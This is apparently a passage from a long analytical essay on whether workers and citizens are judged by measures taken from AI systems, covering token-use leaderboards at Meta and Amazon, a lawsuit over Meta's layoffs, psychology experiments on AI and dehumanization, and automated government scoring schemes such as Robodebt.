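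Hardly anything in this section passes the source test. Factories used takt time, and restaurant owners worried about theft, long before there were AI systems to evaluate. The robots in Amazon's warehouses do influence how fast people work, because they bring shelves to each picker, often one straight after another. In this they are much like an assembly line, which also brings work to people at a set pace. Project Soteria suggested leaving 10 to 15 seconds between shelves, but Amazon rejected this too. It would be transfer if Amazon based a picker's expected rate on what a picking robot could do, but the company says it bases the rate on what her colleagues do.

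## Are employees now judged by measures taken from AI systems?

Amazon and several other technology companies have counted the tokens their office staff use when they work with AI tools. This measure exists only because of language models, whereas Amazon could count the items scanned by its warehouse workers without using AI. Some employers now expect people to work at a pace that AI makes possible, and 26 Meta employees allege that the company used token counts to help choose whom to lay off. These cases include the clearest evidence so far that employers judge people by measures taken from AI systems, though most of it comes from press reports and an undecided legal dispute.

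### What a token count measures

AI developers charge for each token a tool reads or writes. An employer's bill can therefore show how much each person used, and ranking staff by usage costs almost nothing extra.

The token count depends heavily on how someone works. At each step of a long job, a language model generally has to process the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 10,000 at the tenth, for a total of 55,000. After 20 steps the total is 210,000. An engineer who starts a fresh conversation after the tenth step uses 55,000 tokens twice, or 110,000. If she gets the same result with about half the tokens, she will still rank lower than a colleague who let the conversation run on.

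Researchers who evaluate AI systems treat tokens as a cost, so they consider a system better if it needs fewer of them for the same result. The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon reverse this standard by ranking the employees who use the most tokens highest.

A company that wants its staff to try a new AI tool can use token counts to see who hasn't, because their count will be zero. But the difference between 100 million tokens and 200 million is very little evidence of who works better.

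Managers use token counts anyway because they can't easily tell what AI has contributed, according to *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (roughly "When tokens become performance, employees are driven onto a new racetrack", 2026), an essay from the Chinese business site Huxiu. A feature may be ready early because of AI or because the customer asked for something simpler, and an engineer who submits more code may also submit more bugs. Token use is much easier to measure. It also gives employees a way to impress their managers. HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing as companies grapple with growing AI costs* points out that some run up their use to show that they support the company's plans for AI.

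Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*. At $5 per million tokens, that minimum is 50 billion tokens a year. Nvidia sells the chips that process them, so Huang has a commercial reason to want engineers to use more tokens.

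### Two leaderboards

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", apparently named after Anthropic's Claude models. According to Huxiu, it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users, and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, though Meta's actual cost is not public.

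That averages about 108,000 tokens a second, day and night. Nobody can read or write nearly that fast, so the figure mostly reflects how much work the employee left AI agents to do on their own, and you can't tell from it whether that work was worth doing.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had praised an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned and became five to ten times as productive as a result. If Bosworth was right, heavy use can indicate high output. But that engineer would look the same on the leaderboard as one who left an agent running all night for nothing. Neither Bosworth nor Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was in the leaderboard's top 250.

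The leaderboard closed two days after it became public. Since an employee built it, it is better evidence of what staff thought would impress people than of how managers judged them. Its source was clearly AI, but no report shows that anyone lost pay or a promotion because of their rank, so it doesn't pass the use test. Meta's formal reviews are stronger evidence. Its head of human resources had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus in 2026, and *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) says that reviews now depend partly on how much employees use AI. Impact and amount of use are different standards, because someone could use AI rarely but to great effect.

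Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon introduced a weekly target for AI use, which it wanted over 80% of its developers to meet, and ranked them by the tokens they consumed. The ranking, KiroRank, covered use of Amazon's own coding platform, Kiro. Some employees soon began giving AI agents unnecessary work to raise their scores, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, describes it as running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks.

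This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. Before the ranking, an engineer had little reason to run an AI agent unless she thought it would help, so heavy use was some evidence that she found it useful. The ranking gave her another reason to run one, so managers could no longer infer much from the token count, even if KiroRank still counted perfectly.

Cheating also cost Amazon money. An employee who wastes 100 million tokens a day at $5 per million adds $500 a day to the bill. Cheating on the weekly target cost less, because one pointless request a week would satisfy it, but for the same reason managers could learn even less about anyone's work from that target.

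Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* says Amazon shut KiroRank on May 29, and quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of engineering, asking staff not to use AI just for the sake of it. On October 27, Amazon published guidelines for its engineers and their managers. In the guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, Amazon says that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, and that it is certain AI will be central to software engineering.

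Winner's theory suggested that a company that spent heavily on AI would treat its use as an achievement, whether or not the work improved. Amazon did so briefly and then stopped. Cost was probably a large part of the reason, and it may be enough by itself to make a company stop rewarding waste. Landymore reports that by April 2026, engineers at Uber had spent the company's entire AI budget for the year, and an Nvidia vice president said computing cost his team far more than its employees did.

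### Keeping pace with AI

Counting someone's tokens doesn't compare her with a machine. Some employers have come closer to doing that.

In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that before asking for more people, a team must show why it can't get the work done with AI. He also said that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. The hiring rule is very close to Grover's benchmark inversion, in which people have to justify replacing an AI. Grover's essays named no employer as an example, and Shopify is one.

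The rule applies to positions, though, and a manager can turn down a new position without judging anyone. It concerns economic value, specifically whether Shopify should pay for another person when software might be cheaper. Companies have long asked managers to show that they need new staff, and some of Shopify's managers may have had no trouble doing so. To measure the rule's effect, a researcher would need to know how many requests Shopify refused because of AI and whether the AI then did the work.

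Current employees face more direct pressure. In May 2025, Noam Scheiber reported in The New York Times that some Amazon programmers thought their work had begun to resemble warehouse work. They said managers had raised output goals, become less forgiving about deadlines and pressed them to use AI. One said his team was about half its previous size but had to produce roughly as much code. Amazon said it regularly checks whether teams have enough staff.

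If each member of a team of ten wrote 100 units of code a month, a team of five would have to write 200 each to match its output. This new standard for the same job passes the source test if managers set it because of what AI can do, which is what the programmers describe. But a company that wanted to cut costs might have halved the team anyway and mentioned AI because it sounded better. A handful of interviews can't settle which happened or how common it was.

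Being expected to match a colleague who uses an AI system is different from being expected to match the system itself. Amazon's managers expected programmers to produce what a person with an AI tool supposedly could. As far as the reports show, nobody asked them to write code unaided as fast as a model can. The standard they faced is more reasonable, but managers can easily set it too high if they count the time AI saves in writing code and forget the time programmers spend checking it.

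The pace of work can also rise without a target. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees, and described the results in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Even so, employees worked faster, took on tasks that other people used to do, and let work spread into breaks and evenings. Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which faster work raises expectations of speed, people rely more on AI to meet those expectations, and this reliance leads them to attempt even more.

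The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this AI caused. It fits Winner's idea that people may adopt a technical standard without anyone enforcing it, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people enjoyed being able to do more, at least at first. Either way, a manager who later bases a target on what these employees achieve will be using a pace that AI helped to create, and may sincerely believe that it is a normal human pace.

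### The lawsuit against Meta

In April 2026, Meta announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and in May it notified the employees affected. Twenty-six of them sued on July 13. Wiessner, a Reuters reporter, says this appears to be the first case against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

The employees allege that Meta used several internal systems to score and rank staff. According to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026), these included records of keystrokes and other activity, dashboards of token use, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their central claim, that Meta did not rely on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

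All 26 had taken legally protected leave, about half of them because of pregnancy or to care for family. They allege that the systems kept scoring them while they were away, and that their scores fell as a result. Suppose two engineers each use 10 million tokens in every month they work. The one who works all year scores 120 million, while the one who takes four months of parental leave scores 80 million.

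Meta could correct this by dividing each total by the months worked, which would give both engineers 10 million. That wouldn't help an employee whose disability slows her while she is at work, and it might not fully help someone returning from leave if her colleagues had spent those months learning new tools. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's advice to employers, says the suit proves nothing yet but should prompt companies to check what their supposedly neutral measures count.

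Part of the employees' case relies on disparate impact, the legal principle that a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and isn't necessary for the job. So for that part, the employees don't have to prove that anyone at Meta wanted to punish people for taking leave.

Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a human resources director at the company. Doan says business leaders chose whom to lay off by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. She also says they selected none of the 26 because of leave or disability.

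Both sides could be partly right. A human manager can make the final decision and still rely on a performance rating, and the employees say that Meta based its ratings partly on their adoption of AI. If so, token use could have influenced the layoffs even if no AI system chose who lost their job. But Meta made AI a focus of its reviews for 2026 and sent the layoff notices in May of that year, so any earlier ratings it used may have had little to do with AI use.

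Other allegations, even if true, would not show that employees are judged by measures taken from AI systems. Employers counted keystrokes long before language models existed, so that measure did not come from AI. One employee says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. That would be evidence of discrimination, but not of the use of a score. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) mentions an earlier case, *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that allegedly discriminated against older job applicants. The complaint in that case is that software judged the applicants, and software can do that by traditional standards such as experience.

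### What the judge decided

The employees had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta through arbitration, a private process outside the courts. They asked the federal judge, William Orrick, to block the layoffs in the meantime, and on July 17 he refused. He said they lacked the evidence to show that Meta had used AI to choose whom to lay off, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He also found that arbitration could later compensate them for most of what they stood to lose, such as pay, health insurance and shares.

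He did find that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a phrase their lawyers emphasised. This means that the dispute deserved investigation. It is a lower standard than showing that they would probably win, which Sellers says they had not done. Orrick said that testing the credibility of Meta's witnesses would require exchanging evidence in arbitration.

Four of the employees held work visas that Meta sponsored and, if dismissed, would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes Orrick as saying that this harm was more than speculation and might justify blocking their dismissal. He ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them.

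On August 24, Orrick considered a longer-lasting order to protect the employees' jobs and benefits but said they were unlikely to get one, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win, and he thought their claims were likely better suited to arbitration, where they could still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. He did not find that Meta ignored token counts or treated the employees fairly.

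The public may never learn the answer. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects arbitrators to decide the claims confidentially. According to a Reuters analysis carried by Euronext, workers often know little about how their employers use AI, and many have given up their right to sue. So the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that employers don't use such scores in dismissals, though it isn't evidence that they do.

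### Correction or a new measure?

Companies quickly dropped the crudest AI metrics, which is the best evidence against the idea that such metrics are taking over. Claudeonomics ended within days of becoming public, and Amazon closed KiroRank in the same month that reporters described employees cheating on it. These companies would have had no reason to object to wasted tokens if they had stopped caring about useful work.

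Companies that give up leaderboards may still measure how employees use AI. Angie Jones, a former vice president at the payments company Block, expects companies to start measuring how efficiently people use tokens. This would be closer to how researchers judge AI systems, where a low cost per task counts in a system's favor. In that sense, the supposed correction could apply AI measures to employees more fully than the leaderboards did.

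Efficiency is a better measure than volume, because wasting tokens lowers the score. But someone still has to decide what counts as output. Suppose one engineer fixes 20 easy bugs with 40 million tokens, or 2 million each, and another fixes five difficult ones with 25 million, or 5 million each. The first looks much more efficient, but the second may have done more for the company. If their bonuses depend on the score, both have a reason to leave difficult bugs to someone else.

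*Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, December 2026) reports that managers at Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, consider AI in performance reviews but give no credit for how much employees use it or how much time it saves them. Tim Seamans, the vice president responsible, says the company wants to reward the value people create. About half the employees have set themselves goals such as earning a certificate in AI skills.

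This removes the incentive to waste tokens, but it doesn't necessarily make the job easier. An employee who uses AI to finish a day's work by three o'clock gets no credit for the two hours she saved unless she does something valuable with them. Mimecast also bases bonuses partly on company targets that, according to Seamans, don't require AI but are "almost unachievable" without rethinking the work around AI. AI has therefore affected how high the targets are, even though employees aren't competing against it.

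Mimecast hasn't stopped counting tokens either. AI agents regularly send managers reports on each employee's use of AI and token efficiency. Seamans says that people who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to fall short in their reviews. He may only be predicting that they will miss their targets. But if he means that managers should mark them down for their attitude, the company is in effect still scoring AI use. The review of an employee who met every target without AI would show which he meant, because a company that cared only about value would rate her well.

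Amazon's record is fairly reassuring on the displacement test, because when its employees pursued tokens at the expense of useful work, the company told them to stop. Mimecast's system is harder to judge, because its stated aim is still valuable work, and Stoller's report includes no case in which that aim and the measure favoured different people.

### Are technology companies typical?

All the employers in these cases are technology companies, and several of them sell AI, chips or computing power. They have an unusually strong reason to believe in AI and to want their employees to be seen using it. Their programmers also do much of their work through tools that record every token. A hospital could count the tokens a nurse uses to write up her notes, but most of her work with patients doesn't use any.

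Journalists also cover Meta and Amazon more than they cover a regional insurance company, so press reports could make the practice look either more common or more confined to large technology companies than it is. A Huxiu essay describes similar pressure in China, but the evidence is what a friend told the essay's author. After a round of layoffs, the friend's employer gave staff free tokens and ranked employees by how many they used. The friend had heard that people at other companies paid for their own AI subscriptions, which could cost from a few hundred to 2,000 yuan a month, as much as a month's rent in Shanghai. If one of those companies ranked employees by use, the ranking would partly measure what they could afford.

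Other employers sometimes copy the practices of technology companies. A bank or law firm that gives its staff AI tools will have the same kind of usage data as Amazon and may face the same demand to show that the tools were worth buying. But it could learn from KiroRank and never publish a ranking. The surveys of algorithmic management described earlier can't show whether other employers are copying the practice, because they ask whether software monitors or evaluates people, not whether the score is a token count. A more useful survey would ask managers outside the technology industry whether AI use affects pay or promotion, and whether they have raised anyone's targets because of what AI can do.

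## Does comparison with machines change how people regard one another?

Vallor and Grover worry that people who keep hearing how well machines perform will come to value one another less. This would be a deeper change than ranking staff by the tokens they use, which an employer can do without thinking less of them as people. Psychologists have begun to test parts of this worry. In the most relevant experiments, machines that seemed to understand emotions slightly lowered people's view of other humans, while machines that were only clever did not.

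### Seeing people as machine-like

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two kinds of dehumanization. Animalistic dehumanization means seeing people as lacking what separates humans from animals, such as self-control and reason. Mechanistic dehumanization means seeing them as machine-like, without warmth, feeling or individuality. Mechanistic dehumanization differs from contempt. A customer may think a shop assistant is lazy and rude without doubting that she has feelings, and a manager may admire a tireless packer while forgetting that she gets lonely.

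Most dehumanization that likens people to machines is mild. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" fit other people. Someone who answers 3 instead of 2 still believes everybody is human.

Capability metrics don't measure warmth, so a manager who knows nurses only by their response times learns nothing about how warm they are. This is another example of Borgmann's hidden machinery, but failing to notice a nurse's warmth is different from believing that she has none.

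### Assimilation and contrast

Comparing two things can make them seem more alike, which psychologists call assimilation, or more different, which they call contrast. In one experiment, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and as less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan. Lauda seemed close enough to them that they saw some of his athleticism in themselves, but Jordan was so exceptional that he made them feel ordinary.

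*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) applies this idea to machines. People generally think that a machine has less of a mind than a person does. If a machine seems so similar to a person that they no longer clearly distinguish the two, their opinion of the machine should rise and their opinion of people should fall. If it seems completely different, the comparison should remind them of what is special about people.

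*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that people show less generosity and moral concern towards artificial agents than towards humans, although they trust both about equally. If comparison with machines leads someone to see a receptionist as more like a chatbot, they might therefore care less about how she is treated.

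### Dancing robots and X-ray vision

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill ran five main studies with people they recruited online, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first, 195 people watched one of two videos of the same humanoid robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. They then said how much they would support three policies: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear a wristband that times their every movement. Those who had seen the robot dance supported the policies more on average.

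The table compares people who encountered a socially or emotionally capable machine ("warm AI") with people who encountered a less warm one. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages relative to how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive d here means that warm AI led participants to treat people more harshly or see them as less human.

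| Study | People | Warm AI and comparison | Measure | After warm AI | After comparison | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Dancing robot, obstacle-course robot | Support for harsh policies, 1–7 | 3.04 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 451 in both halves | Same robots, ordinary abilities | Dehumanization, 1–7 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| 2 | (as above) | Same robots, with X-ray and infrared vision | Dehumanization, 1–7 | 2.83 | 3.16 | −0.37 |
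| 3 | 651 in three groups | Therapy program, survey program | Dehumanization, 1–7 | 3.12 | 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | Articles saying AI can or can't understand emotion | Humanness of a person, 0–100 | 77.76 | 83.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 331 | Assistant that adapts to moods, assistant that writes summaries | Humanness of a human operator, 0–100 | 83.73 | 88.31 | 0.23 |

The last two studies also gave people choices with small real consequences. In Study 4, participants read an article about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between Amazon and Costco for a $25 gift card they could win. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In Study 5, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff. Of those who had read about the warm assistant, 37% donated, compared with 50% of the other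 group.

Study 3 is the most useful for judging the effect of capability metrics, because it included a third program that made medical diagnoses. Participants thought this program was better at thinking than the survey program, but no better at feeling. The two groups viewed people about the same way, with dehumanization scores of 2.92 and 2.86.

Study 2 supports the same conclusion. A dancing robot with X-ray vision led people to dehumanize others less, presumably because nobody would mistake its abilities for a person's. If people dehumanized others because machines make humans look incompetent, the robot should have led them to do so more. A model that reads a thousand documents a minute may seem just as alien as the robot. These results count against the simple claim that impressive scores for machines degrade people.

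These results don't rule out such an effect. The diagnosis and survey groups differed by 0.06 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.24. The top of that range is close to the 0.26-point difference between the therapy and survey groups. Kim and McGill also didn't ask anyone to compare a worker's speed or accuracy with a machine's. And many chatbots now both reason well and converse warmly, so people may seldom meet one that only reasons well.

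Most of the studies lacked a control group that encountered no AI, so it is also unclear how much warm AI lowered people's view of others. In Study 4, the comparison article stressed that AI lacks human empathy and intuition, which may have made readers think better of people. An earlier version of the gift-card experiment, in the appendix to *AI-induced dehumanization*, gives some reason to suspect this. After reading about emotionally capable AI, 93% chose Amazon, compared with 74% after reading that AI would never really feel anything. In a separate pretest, 40 people read only the article about Amazon, and 80% chose its card. The two AI articles may therefore have pushed readers in opposite directions, though 40 people are too few to be sure.

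The timing wristband, the scenario closest to algorithmic management, produced the weakest result. Support for it averaged 2.97 after the dancing video and 2.58 after the other video, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

### The AI effect

Two other psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, found something like contrast. They listed ten attributes that people think humans share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that people think are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. In their main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving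 had the same effect.

The researchers had also expected people to say that logic and the other shared attributes mattered less, but people did not say this. The result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who draws a gloomy lesson from Daston's history of calculation. However, people could still consider language essential to being human while paying writers much less.

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people will get used to AI's advances. Their results are compatible with Kim and McGill's. People can take pride in humour and love as long as they think machines lack them, but a machine that seems to have them may produce assimilation instead.

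The AI effect isn't necessarily good for everyone. If people come to regard warmth as more essential to being human, they may think less of someone who seems cold. For example, they might regard a shy warehouse worker less highly than a charming salesman. Ratings of abstract attributes can't show whether this happens, because participants weren't judging particular people.

### Who can be made to suffer?

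Small changes in how human someone seems would matter more if they affected what others are willing to do to that person. *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation* (Stanley and Kay, 2024) reports eight experiments and two supplementary ones on this link, with 5,923 participants in total. People objected less to the exploitation of workers who seemed to lack warmth and emotion, apparently because they thought such workers could endure hardship better. How competent, dependable or likeable the workers seemed did not explain the result.

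The effect also ran in the other direction. Participants who learned that workers were being exploited saw them as more machine-like. This could create a vicious circle. For example, if a depot sets a punishing pace for its sorters, outsiders could conclude that the sorters must be tough and unfeeling, and then find the pace more acceptable.

Such a circle could have started without AI, at a depot in 1985 for example, and it may help explain why customers tolerate hard conditions in warehouses. AI metrics would add to the problem only if they made workers seem less emotional, and Kim and McGill's study of the diagnosis program gives little reason to expect that. But employers could still start the circle by treating people harshly to keep up with machines.

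### Working for an algorithm

Software that assigns and rates work could affect how people see one another even if nobody compares them with a machine. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024), 229 full-time employees rated the status of their jobs on a scale from 1 to 7, then imagined an algorithm replacing their boss. The average rating fell from 5.14 to 4.67. In a larger study of 802 people, those who rated a colleague in a new job rated her status 4.32 on average if her manager was a person and 3.84 if it was an algorithm.

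Status here means how much others respect or admire someone, not their moral worth. Participants seemed to reason that algorithms can manage only simple work, so anyone managed by one must have a simple job. This is almost the reverse of what Grover fears, because the workers lost status when observers underrated the algorithm, not when its performance impressed them.

In another study, Jago and colleagues had 202 people invent names for a coffee shop. GPT-3, an early language model, gave all of them feedback and a score out of 50, but half believed that their manager was a person. Those who knew it was an algorithm thought the company saw them as lower in status (an average rating of 3.17 afterwards, compared with 3.63) and treated them with less respect. Since the same system managed everybody, the difference must have come from what people believed about it. The study took place before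 ChatGPT came out, and the effect may be weaker now that more people think AI can handle difficult work.

The effect may also extend to how workers treat each other. In an experiment reported in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), Armin Granulo and three colleagues paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker. When later asked to advise others on writing slogans, workers who had been under the algorithm offered roughly 20% less advice, and the advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so an employer who checked only the slogans wouldn't have noticed a problem.

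In a further study, Granulo's team varied what the algorithm was for. People became less willing to help when it evaluated performance, but not when it planned and scheduled work. This is some of the best evidence that scoring people, and not just directing them with software, can affect how they treat their colleagues. But the participants in that study read about a workplace rather than working in one, and the slogan writers were strangers working online. In the team's survey of transport and logistics workers, regular contact with colleagues seemed to protect people's willingness to help.

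Employees may also feel that their employer sees them as less human. HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments from Hong Kong with nearly 700 participants. When AI made career decisions, such as promotions, participants felt less committed to their employer and more inclined to quit or retaliate. Choi Sungwoo, who led the research, says people feel the company is treating them as numbers. HRD doesn't give the size of the effects, and employees feeling dehumanized doesn't show that managers see them as less human.

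*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), by contrast, found almost no resentment. In the experiment, 382 people did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but people remained as motivated as before and thought their treatment no less fair. They reacted less emotionally to the AI's judgement than to a person's. Losing a promotion matters more than losing money on a short online task, which may explain part of the conflict with the Hong Kong results. But workers can also be easier to exploit if they accept treatment from a machine that they would resent from a person.

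AI evaluation can also change the work people do. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) told some workers on a real online task that an AI would judge their work, and others that people would. Workers who expected an AI judge produced more, but their work was of lower quality than that of workers who produced the same amount expecting human judges. They may have assumed that an AI would give more weight to quantity, and adopted that standard without anyone asking them to.

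### Lower pay for using AI

The companies that ranked employees by token use rewarded them for using AI, but other people often penalize workers for it. In *The AI Penalty*, Jin Kim (not the Kim of the robot experiments), Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) report 13 studies with 4,956 people, who consistently chose lower pay for workers who had used AI than for those who hadn't. The result held across different tasks and forms of payment, both in hypothetical cases and when participants set real payments for gig workers.

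Participants thought the AI users had made less effort and contributed fewer of the main ideas. The pay penalty remained regardless of how good participants thought the work was. Workers who made the central creative decisions themselves recovered most of the lost pay.

People judge AI users harshly in other ways. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 1,215 participants rated imaginary employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model.

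*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which workers ranked 20 real people by how well they expected each person to do in the next job. The workers could see each person's accuracy and reliance on AI in the last job. They ranked heavy AI users lower, even though they had just been judged in the same way themselves. This needn't be prejudice, since someone who owed her accuracy mostly to an AI system might do worse next time.

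People cared about effort and about whose ideas were in the work, which are old human standards. If they had judged each other mainly by capability metrics, they should have been happy to pay for good, quick work however the worker produced it. The AI penalty is therefore evidence against a general shift towards judging people as machines. But a worker can still be paid less for using AI, and her employer may also mark her down for using too little.

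### From a questionnaire to a social norm

Many of these studies are vignette experiments, in which people read a short description and then answer questions about it. Because researchers randomly assign the versions people read, they can be fairly confident about what caused the difference in the answers. But participants answer within minutes of reading about an imaginary worker, so these experiments don't show whether the effects last. Kim and McGill say only that the effects they found are at least temporary.

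A social norm is something people expect of one another and are prepared to enforce, and it can take years to develop. Somebody who talks to a friendly chatbot every day might gradually expect less of people, or might stop noticing the chatbot. We can't learn which from a questionnaire completed in one afternoon, or find out what happens when people have to defend their views to others. A manager who wanted to put workers in capsule rooms would have to persuade colleagues and possibly a union, and might give up the idea in the process.

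Vignettes also leave out most of what people know about each other. A colleague of ten years has told you about her children and her bad back, so a video of a dancing robot seems unlikely to change how you see her. The results may apply better to strangers, such as delivery drivers and call-centre agents, whom customers deal with for a minute or two.

In an experiment reported in *How Human is AI?* (2026), people wrote emails to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required test after talking to ChatGPT. Those who had just blamed ChatGPT for poor work expressed more negative emotion in their emails than those who had praised ChatGPT, with average scores of 2.21 and 1.38. A bad mood would explain this just as well as a lower opinion of people would, and the experiment doesn't show whether the difference lasted until the next day.

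Surveys of workers are more realistic but worse at identifying causes. Arora, Mittal and Dhankar (2025) asked 417 gig workers in and around Delhi about algorithmic management, isolation and feeling like an object. Platforms that manage people by algorithm may also pay them badly and leave them to work alone, so the survey can't easily isolate the effect of the algorithm. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute are testing whether language models change how people see others and whether this affects how much they help or harm them, in a project due to end in December 2026.

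A company with several call centres could run a better test. It could introduce a warm-sounding voice assistant at a randomly chosen half of them and record for a year how often callers abused the human agents. To test the effect of capability metrics, it could also show some randomly chosen supervisors how fast and accurate the assistant was. If those supervisors became less willing to let a tired agent take a break, that would be much better evidence for Grover's fear than any rating of an imaginary worker.

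## Are people judged by such measures as citizens, outside work?

Governments and companies have used computers to score people for decades, for example to decide who gets a loan or whose tax return needs checking. This is transfer only if the measure itself is taken from machines. An official who marked someone down by hand for being slower than a chatbot would be using such a measure, but a computer that scored people on a long-standing standard such as honesty would not. The best-known scandals over government scoring resemble the case of the computer using an old standard.

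### Suspected debts and suspected fraud

From 2015, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* gives social policy professor Peter Whiteford's explanation of its main flaw. For many people, the scheme spread their annual income evenly over the year, compared this average with the income they had reported while on benefits, and based a debt on the difference.

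Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore treat her as having hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and demand back money she was entitled to. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

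The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A court approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also planned to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and from the income tests that could otherwise have reduced some victims' benefits.

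In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and often demanded that they repay everything. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says that automated risk profiling contributed to the harsh enforcement. It also describes two related Dutch systems. A court found SyRI, a risk-scoring system, unlawful. FSV was the tax authority's record of fraud warnings, which drew on its own files, other public bodies and outside parties. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that FSV had no legal basis and that its purpose was too vague.

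Robodebt estimated what people owed, and the Dutch systems estimated how likely they were to commit fraud. Neither estimate is a capability metric, because neither measures how fast or accurately a person can do something. The schemes pass the use test, because people lost money, but fail the source test, because officials were looking for overpayments and fraud long before there were AI systems to evaluate.

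Capability metrics might even have protected the victims if officials had applied them to the software. The Australian government could have measured the scheme's accuracy before sending out demands by checking the averaged debts against payslips in a few hundred cases.

### Points for being unable to work

The UK's Work Capability Assessment comes closer to measuring capability. The government introduced it in 2008 to decide whether illness or disability limits someone's ability to work enough for them to qualify for certain benefits. An assessor goes through a list of physical and mental activities and awards points for what the claimant can't do. A claimant usually needs 15 points to qualify.

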